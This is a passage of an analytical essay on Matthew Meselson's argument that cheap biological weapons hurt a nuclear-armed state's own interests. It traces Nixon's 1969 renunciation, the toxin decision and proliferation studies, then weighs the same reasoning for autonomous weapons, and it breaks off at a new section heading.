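# Meselson's "poor man's atomic bomb" argument and the self-interested case for limiting AI

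## Meselson's argument and its premises

In the 1960s Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, argued that the United States should give up its biological weapons (weapons that spread living disease-causing organisms) because they were cheap. The country already had a very expensive nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from pioneering an inexpensive way to kill the population of a city, and a good deal to lose if poorer countries adopted it. The argument appeals to a state's interest in its own security and does not depend on whether the weapon is immoral. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, which gives people who hope to persuade governments to limit autonomous weapons or advanced AI a reason to study how the argument worked.

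The programme had grown fast. The Army did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, ran tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and in the South Pacific, and built large production facilities at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, January 1970), an edited transcript of his Senate testimony, Meselson put research and development on chemical and biological weapons together at $100–200 million a year, up from about $10 million at the end of the Korean War. In 1963 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons; China tested its first bomb the next year. Other countries had no strategic weapon, meaning one able to destroy cities or populations rather than one for the battlefield.

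### The visit to Fort Detrick

In 1963, Meselson was 33 and known among biologists for a 1958 experiment with Franklin Stahl that confirmed how DNA copies itself. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then very new, hired him and five other academics for the summer and assigned him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He told his boss he knew nothing about them and asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. The CIA could tell him very little about other countries' work on these weapons, and he went to Fort Detrick to learn about his own country's.

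Meselson described the visit in the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), a podcast from a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. His guide was Leroy Fothergill, an immunologist who had taught at Harvard Medical School. When they came to a seven-storey building with fake windows, Meselson asked what went on inside. Fothergill told him that they made anthrax there, because biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones and would save money. By the time he was back at his desk in Washington, or soon after, Meselson had concluded that this reasoning was backwards. If a weapon could devastate a city, the United States should want it to cost so much that nobody else could buy it.

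Meselson told the story again at 94, in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, where he asked, "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" The two accounts agree on every important point, but both are recollections from more than fifty years after the event. In the later interview he mistakenly credits Ronald Reagan with a missile-defence proposal that senators were debating in 1969, under Nixon, so the dialogue he recalls is probably approximate too. His reasoning is more certain, since he wrote it down in 1969.

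In the 2019 interview, Meselson said that the illogic of the programme moved him only in that it made him realise he could convince any reasonable person. He himself objected because he hated to see biology, his science, used this way, and because he feared a kind of warfare so furtive that nobody could tell when it had begun or ended, which would wear away the difference between war and peace. By his own account, then, the argument from cheapness was a way to persuade people who did not need to share his deeper objections.

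### What he put on paper in 1969

Meselson recalled writing papers inside the agency after the visit. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes none of them in its list of key documents, and the datable record starts in 1969. He testified in closed session on 30 April that year, and the government printed the censored transcript in June as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson 1969), a September paper for private circulation, states the argument most concisely. It argues that the United States could already threaten whole populations with its nuclear forces, so it did not need lethal germ weapons for that purpose. Meselson continued, "Our major interest is to keep other nations from acquiring them."

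Meselson's immediate aim in the paper was to get the United States to join the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against the first use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". This aim was narrower than disarmament, because the treaty leaves states free to research, produce and stockpile both kinds of weapon and to retaliate with them. The United States had proposed the ban on gas at Geneva in 1925, and Poland suggested adding germs. Then the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion and parts of the chemical industry organised against ratification. The Senate never voted, and President Truman withdrew the treaty in 1947. By September 1969 the Protocol had 84 parties, including every nuclear power except the United States.

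The September paper argues for a promise not to use the weapons first, but not for renunciation, a state's decision to give up a class of weapon whether or not others do the same. Meselson had made that further argument in April. Pressed by the committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, he said that he did "not see any sense for the United States in stockpiling biological weapons", and that doing so would stimulate other countries' interest in the weapons and break down the barriers against them. The same reasoning supports both positions. If the main American interest lies in what other countries decide to build, a stockpile harms that interest by encouraging them to build their own, even if the United States has promised not to use it first.

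The *Bulletin* article is the April transcript as edited by Meselson and the editors, so it adds no independent testimony. It does preserve a passage on why a treaty is better than a policy. In a crisis, a president might receive a proposal to use a biological weapon, with advisers recommending it and no time to think. A treaty would protect him from that and, unlike a presidential statement, would bind his successors.

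### The premises

Taken together, these texts yield an argument with four premises:

1. American nuclear forces can already destroy an enemy's population.
2. Biological weapons are far cheaper and simpler to acquire than nuclear weapons.
3. Their proliferation (their spread to states that lacked them) would therefore strengthen weaker states relative to the United States.
4. American renunciation makes other states less likely to acquire them.

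The claim about nuclear forces is the best defended of these. Fulbright pressed Meselson on it, asking whether a stock of germs would add to America's power to retaliate if a Soviet first strike destroyed its land-based missiles. Meselson answered that it would add nothing useful, because nuclear weapons were predictable, while nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work at all. The light weight of germs didn't help either, because thermonuclear warheads were already light and the missile had to carry its own weight in any case. In the September paper he allowed one exception. If unprotected enemy troops trapped a large American force, a disease that disabled without usually killing might buy time for a rescue. He thought the effects too uncertain, and the danger of escalation too great, for this to count for much, but the exception implies that the programme had some small military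 value.

Meselson was less consistent about cost. In September he wrote that germ weapons able to threaten a large city were "much simpler and cheaper to acquire" than nuclear ones, but gave no figures. In April he had disagreed when Senator Stuart Symington suggested that any angry country could acquire such weapons. He thought even Switzerland or Israel could not prepare a reliable biological weapon without a large research and testing effort. His written statement to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations contains both views within a page of each other. He wrote that developing a biological weapon with dependable effects would be costly and sophisticated work, but that such weapons, once developed, could be exceedingly cheap and quick to proliferate.

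Meselson's claim that these weapons are cheap applies only "once developed." He pointed out in the same statement that inventing a weapon usually takes far more skill and effort than reproducing one that somebody else already has. Small states' access to these weapons would therefore depend heavily on what the great powers did and, for a limited time, on how well they kept their results secret. This makes the claim about cheapness weaker than it first looks, since a poor state starting from nothing in 1969 could not have developed the weapons cheaply. It also makes American restraint more important, because if the first version is expensive and the copies are cheap, the country most able to pay for the first version has some control over whether the copies ever exist.

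Meselson told the senators that in a world without barriers against these weapons, the United States could perhaps outmatch every other country and would still be much worse off, because states that could not yet cause great devastation would become able to. In 1969 only a handful of governments could do catastrophic harm to the United States, and a cheap strategic weapon would increase their number. In the September paper he connected this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had opened for signature the year before. If the treaty succeeded in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, they could still turn to germ weapons for the same purpose.

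He saw the same pattern in small wars, where the cheap weapon was nerve gas. Guerrillas with light mortars know where the government's bases are, but the government seldom knows where the guerrillas are. If gas is introduced, the government suffers more from it because its positions are fixed and crowded.

The remaining premise is that American behaviour changes what others do, and Meselson gave several reasons for it. No non-nuclear state was thought to have germ weapons yet, and he believed that this restraint rested partly on a general expectation that nobody would use them. He thought a binding treaty would strengthen that expectation more than another statement of policy, and would settle the doubts that the work at Detrick, Dugway and Pine Bluff had raised abroad. He also told the Senate that a small country that threatened to use germs as a deterrent would be taking an extreme risk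 unless large powers had already made it normal to own them and threaten with them. Finally, abstaining would give the United States standing to object to other countries' weapons. "The only way to outlaw something is to not do it yourself," he told PBS's *Plague War* years later, though he granted that some states had gone ahead anyway.

He also thought that the line had to be simple. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" raises none. Meselson was therefore ready to forgo disabling diseases as well as lethal ones, even in the case of the trapped army. The same facilities could make both, and he saw no technical basis for a clear distinction between them.

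All of this is plausible, but it is conjecture about the minds of foreign officials. Meselson told Statecraft that the slowest step towards a biological weapon is somebody's decision to have one, and that predicting what will happen in somebody's mind is almost hopeless. If the decision is the slowest step, then influencing it is the right thing to attempt, but it is very hard to know whether the attempt has worked.

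### Useless, and dangerous in other hands

At the April hearing, Meselson called biological weapons "ridiculous" as strategic weapons and "useless and foolish" as threats between nuclear powers. He also said that the United States should go to some trouble to keep others from getting them. These claims seem to conflict, because if the weapons are useless, the United States could let its enemies waste money on them.

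Meselson answered that the usefulness of germ weapons depends on what other weapons their owner has. They add almost nothing to a nuclear power's arsenal. If one nuclear power attacked another with germs, the victims would take days to fall ill, and in that time they could fire all their missiles, which would be undamaged. Meselson said that starting such a war would be "absolutely lunatic". Germ weapons might add a great deal to the arsenal of a country without nuclear weapons, because it would otherwise have no strategic weapon at all. When Senator Clifford Case asked whether germs might give such a country a means of retaliation, and so help deter an attack, Meselson agreed. He thought these weapons had "certain advantages for poor countries, small countries".

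This seems right but incomplete. Meselson's main complaint about biological weapons was that they were unreliable, since an attack might kill multitudes or nobody. They are just as unreliable for poor states as for rich ones. The argument still holds if a weak state wants the weapon mainly to frighten others, because a government threatened with the loss of a city cannot count on the weapon failing. It is weaker if the state needs to predict the results of an attack. Meselson more or less accepted this in his written statement, where he thought it unlikely that a small power would try to develop biological weapons "except perhaps as a deterrent threat".

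### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

This idea is usually called "the poor man's atomic bomb", a label that seems to come from other writers rather than Meselson. The phrase doesn't appear in the *Bulletin* version of his testimony or in the Statecraft interview, although both contain the comparison behind it. Other writers have used the label for several different purposes.

The Jewish Virtual Library quotes an early variant of the phrase from a writer named Ponte, who in 1977 called a vat of bacteria "the poor man's H-bomb". Ponte had terrorists in mind, whereas Meselson in 1969 was thinking of governments. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, applies "poor man's atomic bomb" to what American defence planners feared from hostile Third World countries, which is much closer to Meselson's meaning. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan used the phrase in 2009 to describe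 Nixon's reasoning. *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (TRANSCEND Media Service, 2015) rejects the comparison in its title. Meselson himself thought a biological weapon was much less dependable than an atomic bomb, but still attractive to somebody who couldn't get an atomic bomb.

### When renouncing pays

Meselson wrote no formula, but his premises fit into a simple one, the break-even condition. Renouncing pays if the weapon is worth less to its owner than the harm avoided by slowing its spread. Suppose that *n* states might acquire the weapon, that American renunciation lowers the chance for each of them by *d*, and that every newly armed state does the United States a harm *H*. If the programme is worth *V* to the United States, renouncing pays when

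*V* < *n* × *d* × *H*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if there are 20 candidate states and renunciation lowers each one's chance of acquiring the weapon by 5 percentage points, on average one fewer state acquires it. Renouncing is then in the United States' interest if the programme is worth less to it than the harm from one more armed state. If renunciation lowers each chance by only 1 percentage point, the average falls to a fifth of a state, and the programme must be worth less than a fifth of that harm.

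Meselson valued the programme at almost nothing, so he did not need to be precise about the size of the effect, since almost any reduction would be enough. But if renunciation changes nobody's mind, *d* is zero and so is the benefit, however large *H* is. Giving up the weapons could still make sense as a way to save money on something useless, but that reason does not depend on the argument from cheapness. If the owner values a weapon highly, the case for renunciation depends on the size of *d*, the quantity for which Meselson had the least evidence.

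*d* also has a ceiling, because renunciation cannot lower a state's chance of acquisition by 5 percentage points if the chance was only 1 percent to begin with. In 2007 Meselson told John Rezek, managing editor of the *Bulletin*, that a state with no other strategic weapon might once have seen biological weapons as its deterrent, "although none did". Restraint by the great powers may be the reason, or perhaps few governments were ever tempted, in which case there was less proliferation to prevent than the argument supposes. The effect could even be negative for a particular country, if a rival sees the renunciation as an opportunity and pursues the weapons itself.

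*H* also differs between states. By Meselson's reasoning, a nuclear-armed rival gains little from biological weapons because it can already destroy American cities. He told the senators that, leaving aside small non-nuclear nations, what the Soviet Union did in the nuclear field mattered far more than its chemical and biological work. By this reasoning, whether the bargain had been worthwhile depended on the choices of states without nuclear weapons.

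## What persuaded Nixon, and what other states did next

Meselson's argument had been circulating in Washington for six years before Nixon gave up the weapons. By Meselson's account, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took it to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Bundy told the agency to look into the matter itself. Consistent with this, Fisher wrote in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the agency had been studying the arms control side of chemical and biological warfare since November 1963, at the request of the president's adviser. Those studies did not end the programme, and the argument was the same in 1963 and 1969, so the argument alone cannot explain why the programme ended when it did.

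One change was greater publicity. In March 1968 nerve agent from a test at Dugway killed sheep on nearby grazing land, about 6,000 by Meselson's figure. NBC broadcast a documentary about the weapons in February 1969. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported an accident with a chemical weapon on Okinawa, where the Japanese government had not known that the United States kept any. Congress had also begun to ask questions. On 30 April, the day Meselson testified, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the programmes worried him and that the National Security Council should consider them.

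### The 1969 review

Kissinger ordered a study of chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary in the State Department's collection of declassified documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the study was to cover American programmes and plans for using the weapons, the problems that had come up, and the effect on relations with allies. The National Security Council staff wrote that the country had no coherent policy on these weapons and needed one to guide its military planning and its position in arms control talks.

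The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the biological programme. They thought the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons, and they wanted to be able to answer an attack in kind without resorting to nuclear weapons. The president's science advisers disagreed, reporting that germ weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to take effect, so they offered little to a country with a nuclear arsenal. This matched Meselson's argument about the weapons' usefulness on almost every point. A Pentagon analysis office largely agreed with the science advisers, and Laird withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper.

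The committee preparing the president's choices then sent back a draft to have its eleven issues regrouped under biological warfare, chemical warfare and the Geneva Protocol, according to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019). It also asked for a question on the treaty Britain had proposed in July, which would ban only biological weapons. The new grouping made it easier to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

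The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) went to the National Security Council on 10 November. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's 2009 history of the decision lists the paper's arguments against keeping lethal biological weapons: control over their effects was uncertain, the United States did not need them as a deterrent, and keeping them would reduce its flexibility on arms control. Tucker and Mahan do not list the weapons' low cost among these arguments.

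At the council's meeting on 18 November, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the programme, but no one supported him. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, noted the great public interest and said the value of being able to retaliate with germs was "not clear". Nixon agreed with the majority. He added that "the public relations aspect is very important" and asked for a statement presenting the decision as an example of leadership. A week later he announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and would support the British treaty.

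### Why germs and not gas

Tucker and Mahan nevertheless describe Nixon's reasoning in terms of the "poor man's atomic bomb", and some accounts treat preventing proliferation as central to the decision. Officials knew the idea and did not need Meselson to supply it, so unfamiliarity would not explain why cheapness is missing from the listed arguments. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the spread of these weapons, quotes a November 1945 report to the Secretary of War which warned that many countries, "large and small", could develop biological agents without vast expense. U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, said much the same in 1968.

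Meselson's first premise, that nuclear weapons already served the purpose of biological weapons, influenced the review much more clearly. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the argument persuaded anyone. Meselson gave Kissinger papers privately, and they may have persuaded Kissinger or Nixon without anybody recording it. But the known record can be explained without the argument from cheapness, and several other motives are better documented.

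Public relations is one explanation, since Nixon raised it himself. It explains why he wanted to announce something, but not why he gave up biological weapons rather than chemical ones. The scandals of 1968 and 1969 were mainly about chemical weapons. Nerve agent killed the sheep, and the accident on Okinawa involved a chemical munition. A president who wanted only good publicity could have given up nerve gas. Nixon kept it and promised only not to use lethal gas first. He also kept tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

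Moral revulsion has a similar weakness as an explanation. Robert McElroy, in *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), stresses that the public found these weapons repugnant, which is probably why Nixon could win public approval by limiting them. But people had detested poison gas since the First World War, and Nixon's advisers still wanted to keep it.

Some officials saw giving up biological weapons as a way to protect chemical ones. Laird worried that "people who are against biological warfare also go against chemical warfare" and, according to State Department summaries, told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", which lumped the two together. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), begins by abolishing that term. Officials were to refer separately to a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". This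 motive is well documented, but the trade would have made sense only if biological weapons were worth less than chemical ones.

The other explanations therefore depend on the weapons' low military value. Meselson told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want a biological weapon, because commanders could not plan an attack without knowing what the weapon would do. Issues in Science and Technology, however, describes the programme as finally reaching fruition after 25 years, just when Nixon ended it. These accounts can both be true, since the weapons may have improved without any of the services wanting them.

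The comparison with gas also bears on the break-even condition. Meselson had warned that nerve gas would help guerrillas against governments, so the argument from cheapness applied to gas too. Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought nearly worthless, and kept gas, which they valued. His decision shows that a government will give up a weapon when *V*, its worth to the owner, is close to zero, but it shows very little about how much weight he gave to slowing the weapon's spread.

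### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement left open what to do about toxins such as botulinum toxin, which are poisons made by living organisms but are not themselves alive. A chemist could in principle make some of them without the organism. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, so the Army could keep toxins only if they counted as chemical weapons.

As Meselson described it to Statecraft, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were made, mostly to avoid setting a precedent. The State Department wanted to give them all up, because the United States would look bad if it seemed eager to kill people with toxins. Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists made. Kissinger recommended the same, and Meselson guessed that he did so because he needed Laird's help on other matters.

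Meselson sent Kissinger a paper called "What Policy for Toxins". Much of it was technical, but a section on "The Authority and Credibility of the President" drew on a line from a *Washington Post* editorial. As Meselson remembered it, the line was about how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". He cannot have remembered it quite right, since Nixon had not renounced nerve gas, and Tucker and Mahan print a different wording. The point was that an exception for toxins would make the president look foolish. Nixon read his options at Key Biscayne in February 1970 and gave up all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that nobody cared about toxins, and that the section on credibility was the only thing that had mattered to the president.

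This is Meselson's memory, in his nineties, of what Kissinger said about what Nixon thought, so it deserves some caution. A surviving copy of the paper has notes by Kissinger's assistant, which shows that it reached Kissinger's office but not which part of it persuaded anyone. Still, by Meselson's own account, Nixon was persuaded by an appeal to his reputation, taken from a newspaper, rather than by the argument Meselson called "unbeatable", and the military stakes were again very small.

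Meselson concluded that persuaders should imagine the arguments from the listener's side. The passage he credits with success includes none of his own deeper objections to germ warfare. He normally left politics out of such papers because he saw himself as a scientific and military adviser, but he made an exception here because the words were so apt.

Meselson also had unusual access to Kissinger. The two used to eat lunch in the same Harvard building. After Nixon appointed Kissinger, they ran into each other on an airport ramp. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space. Kissinger passed it on to Nixon and reported that it had made a big impression. Meselson advises people working on other weapons to go to the top, though he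 doubts that most of them can.

### A treaty without inspections

The British proposal became the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It took effect in 1975 but has no verification system for parties to check that others are complying. Governments later tried and failed to negotiate one in Geneva, where Meselson was on the American delegation at one meeting. He blamed the drug industry's trade association, which assumed that companies would object to inspectors in their factories. Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, told him that Merck would welcome inspectors, but by then the United States had pulled out of the talks.

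Meselson thinks a treaty is worth having even without inspections because it gives officials an argument against starting a secret weapons programme. He credits this reasoning to a friend who had negotiated on chemical weapons for the Soviet Union. A committee usually decides whether to start such a programme. The generals may be in favour, but if there is a treaty, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if the other side discovers the violation, since heads of state need to be able to believe each other.

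The argument did not work in the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. At its peak the programme employed 65,000 people, according to figures collected by Poor Toulabi. The American programme had employed about 3,400. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet programme continued.

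The Soviet case weakens two parts of Meselson's argument. He thought biological weapons were useless to a nuclear power, but the Soviet Union put enormous resources into them, partly for strategic use. He also thought American restraint would encourage restraint in others, but it did not have that effect on the Soviet Union. Meselson could reply that biological weapons added little to the danger from Soviet missiles. But the large Soviet programme was developing the kind of weapon that small states might copy, even though the United States had given up its own.

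### Did poorer states want the weapon?

Meselson was mainly worried about states without nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested statistically whether countries treat chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones. They recorded which countries had pursued or possessed each type between 1945 and 2000, with roughly 7,000 observations, each covering one country in one year. They estimated how a country's chance of starting one kind of programme depended on whether it had, or was seeking, the other kinds. They found that countries seeking one type of weapon tended to seek the others, and that countries with nuclear weapons lost interest in chemical and biological ones. They took this loss of interest as support for the idea of a "poor man's atomic bomb".

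Poor Toulabi reran the analysis with his own data because he thought Horowitz and Narang had relied too much on vague American allegations. For example, they counted Afghanistan as seeking chemical weapons, although according to one of their two sources, the Afghan government was highly unlikely to have any such capability. The table compares the results for biological weapons. A figure of 2 means a country's risk of starting a biological programme doubles, and 0.5 means it halves.

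| | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Period for the country counts | 1945–2000 | 1946–2010 |
| Countries that pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Countries that possessed them | 11 | 6 |
| Effect of having nuclear weapons | almost 0* | 0.84 |
| Effect of seeking nuclear weapons | 2.26* | 2.60* |
| The same, with control variables | 1.99 | 1.65 |
| Effect of joining the Biological Weapons Convention, with control variables | 0.94 | 0.21* |

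*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

The biggest disagreement is about countries that already have nuclear weapons, and Poor Toulabi's argument is stronger here. In Horowitz and Narang's data, five of the nine nuclear powers already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones. A country cannot start a programme it has already completed, so Horowitz and Narang exclude these five from their model and then find that nuclear powers hardly ever start biological weapons programmes.

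The two analyses are closer on countries still seeking nuclear weapons than Poor Toulabi suggests. He concludes that neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons has a significant effect, but in his simpler model seeking them does raise the risk, by about as much as in the original study. In both studies the effect loses significance once the model includes control variables such as wealth and alliances. It also rests on very few cases, since by the original count only five countries ever pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time. National income made no substantive difference in either analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that biological weapons appeal especially to poor countries. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues found in *Who Pursues the Bomb?* that where a leader studied abroad has contrasting effects on the pursuit of nuclear weapons and of chemical and biological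 ones, which is a different reason to doubt that these weapons are interchangeable.

Other scholars have questioned whether biological weapons are cheap at all. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a state trying to build them faces scientific, financial and organisational barriers. Poor Toulabi, who draws on her work, compares these with the barriers to nuclear weapons. These barriers weaken even Meselson's version of the argument, which requires only that copies be cheap, because a state that copies another's design still has to assemble and run a competent organisation.

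Gregory Koblentz argues that the weapons also make poor deterrents. Their effects are slow and uncertain, and a large attack depends on surprise. To deter its enemies, a government has to let them know what it has, which gives them a chance to prepare. In a 1970s study, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute remarked that the case for a poor man's deterrent had never, to its knowledge, "been voiced by a 'poor man'".

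Iraq comes closest to the case Meselson feared. Its officials said they had wanted biological weapons as a "stopgap" deterrent because a nuclear weapon would take so long. This is hard to reconcile with Meselson's later remark that no state had come to see biological weapons as its deterrent. But the Iraqi effort employed only about 100 people, against several thousand in the nuclear programme, and produced a small stock of weapons that were badly suited to deterrence. Rhodesia and South Africa wanted poisons and germs for assassination, sabotage and fighting guerrillas, not as a replacement for an atomic bomb.

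### Whether American restraint made a difference

Defenders of Meselson's argument can point out that most states never built biological weapons. In Poor Toulabi's data, Israel, France, Egypt and North Korea began programmes between 1946 and 1969, and only Iraq, Rhodesia and South Africa did between 1970 and 2010. No state has acquired the weapons since Iraq in 1990. The data may miss secret programmes, and Poor Toulabi could not determine China's status.

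This is weak evidence that renunciation worked. The rate of new programmes fell by a little more than half after 1969, but with only seven cases, a fall at least that large would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Nixon's decision also reached every country at once, so there are no unaffected countries to compare with the rest. The weapons may have stayed rare because they were hard to build, or because few governments saw a use for them. Alliances may have helped too, since Poor Toulabi found that having a nuclear-armed ally cut the risk of starting a biological programme by more than half.

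His result for the Biological Weapons Convention looks more encouraging, with members only about a fifth as likely as other states to start a programme. But governments that do not want biological weapons have good reason to join, so members may already have lacked interest in them before joining. He thinks the treaty plausibly strengthened a norm that kept some states from starting, though he knows of no state that gave up a programme directly because of it.

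Canada is the only country whose policy clearly changed because of the American renunciation. It ended its offensive research in 1969, and Poor Toulabi reports that Nixon's decision greatly influenced that choice. Canadian scientists had worked so closely with the American programme that carrying on alone would have been difficult. But Canada was an ally, and its programme had never been a threat to the United States.

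## Autonomous weapons as the closest parallel

In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, asked Meselson about a modern version of his argument. People who favour autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, had often told him that the weapons would be "so cheap". Tegmark said Meselson had treated cheapness as a very good argument against a class of weapon.

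Meselson saw "some similarities and some differences". He agreed that even one autonomous weapon in a terrorist's hands could do very undesirable things. But he was "not so sure that you could stop it", partly because he saw a continuous line from the fist through stones, arrows and bullets to the drones armies already had, and perhaps to autonomous weapons. He thought germs and poison gas were really different because they do not work by striking the body. He also knew that the military, including the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was very interested in autonomous weapons.

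Biological weapons had few such backers. Meselson recalled that the highest rank in the office handling chemical and biological weapons was usually colonel, while the artillery and infantry had four-star generals to speak for them. The Army worried about infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted clean ships. The only people who told him he was wrong were those running the programme and "a few really eccentric intellectuals". He expected treaties on "war between robots" to be much more difficult, though he added that he had not thought about the subject and did not know enough to have an opinion.

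His point about continuity has held up well. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay by two outside researchers for West Point's Lieber Institute, describes Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, an AI system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators often spent only twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a human still made each decision, but it was close to one.

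### Interests and morals in the campaign for a ban

The best-known statement of the case for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed. According to GBH (2015), the AI researcher Stuart Russell came up with the idea for the letter and announced it with his colleague Toby Walsh at a conference in Buenos Aires.

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. This is close to Meselson's reasoning about cost and proliferation. But the signatories concluded that an arms race "would not be beneficial for humanity", whereas Meselson told senators what their own country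 stood to lose. A defence minister could agree that the world would be better off without autonomous weapons and still think his country needs them if others are building them.

The letter also appeals to self-interest, but to that of AI researchers, who might face a public backlash if weapons tarnished their field. Some opponents of a ban argue instead that it would hold back AI research. When the podcast's host put this to Meselson, he called the idea that war stimulates basic science "completely backwards". He accepted radar as an exception but said that war more often takes scientists away from fundamental work, as when Francis Crick worked on magnetic torpedoes.

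Other arguments for a ban are moral. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, an essay critical of the campaign, quotes the campaign's claim that letting machines decide who dies "crosses a moral threshold", because machines lack compassion and the judgement to tell civilians from combatants. That objection applies equally to a $500 drone and a $50 million one. Unlike an interest-based argument, it could justify a ban even if the ban hurt the leading military power.

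### How the premises fare

Nothing in the American arsenal makes autonomous weapons redundant the way nuclear weapons made germ weapons redundant. Commanders want autonomy for its speed, which nuclear weapons don't provide. In the Lieber Institute essay's example, a strict rule on human control could slow down an operator on a destroyer in the Red Sea who faces fast-moving threats.

Low cost makes autonomous weapons more attractive to large militaries too. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defense secretary, announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. A rich country has reason to want cheap weapons when its rival can build more ships and missiles, whereas Meselson assumed that a rich country could always rely on expensive ones.

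The Pentagon has also refused to let its suppliers rule these weapons out. When the AI company Anthropic sought contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". OpenAI then agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, which its national security chief said would keep them from running directly on weapons. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian research institute CIGI, the dispute boosted momentum for start-ups trying to build AI that runs directly on weapons.

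The premise about cost looks sound, although most of the evidence concerns drones in general. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) cites a 4,000 percent rise in drone attacks worldwide between 2020 and 2024. The open letter explicitly excluded drones whose human pilots choose the targets, and many of the drones in Ukraine are piloted this way. Some Russian models trail a fibre-optic cable so that the operator keeps control despite jamming. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

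Cheap drones have helped weaker forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia by truck and used them to hit long-range bombers on their airfields. Each drone had a human operator, but the attack shows how a country without nuclear weapons can damage the strategic forces of one that has them. Russia, the stronger side, has also gained from cheap drones. Its short-range drones helped make 2025 much worse for Ukrainian civilians, as casualties from such drones rose 120 percent from the year before, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. Meselson's claim that a cheap weapon favours the weak therefore holds best for groups that could not otherwise mount a serious attack, such as the terrorists he and Tegmark discussed, and less well for wars between states that can both mass-produce the weapon.

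American restraint would also probably not stop other countries from building autonomous weapons now. The 2015 open letter called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead, and several have since done so. Meselson hoped the great powers would withhold the first reliable germ weapons, but they can no longer do this with autonomous weapons, because a country that wants to copy them already has several sources.

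### When the leading state wants the weapon

Germ weapons easily met the break-even condition, *V* < *n* × *d* × *H*, if *V*, their worth to their owner, was close to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that autonomous weapons are worth three times as much to the United States as *H*, the harm from one newly armed state. With 20 candidate states, the United States would gain by renouncing them only if doing so lowered each state's chance of acquiring them by more than 15 percentage points.

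A treaty that also binds a major rival has a better chance of paying. Let *R* be the harm that the rival's autonomous weapons would do, let *p* be the amount by which the treaty lowers the rival's chance of having them, and let *n* count only the other states. The treaty pays when

*V* < *n* × *d* × *H* + *p* × *R*.

If *V* is three times *H*, *R* is four times *H*, and the treaty keeps one other state from arming on average, *p* has to exceed one half. *V* would probably fall too, since the weapons are valuable partly for fighting a rival that has them. The extra term mattered little to Meselson's case against germ weapons, but it may be decisive for autonomous weapons, and *p* depends heavily on whether the parties can catch each other cheating.

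### Verification and stigma

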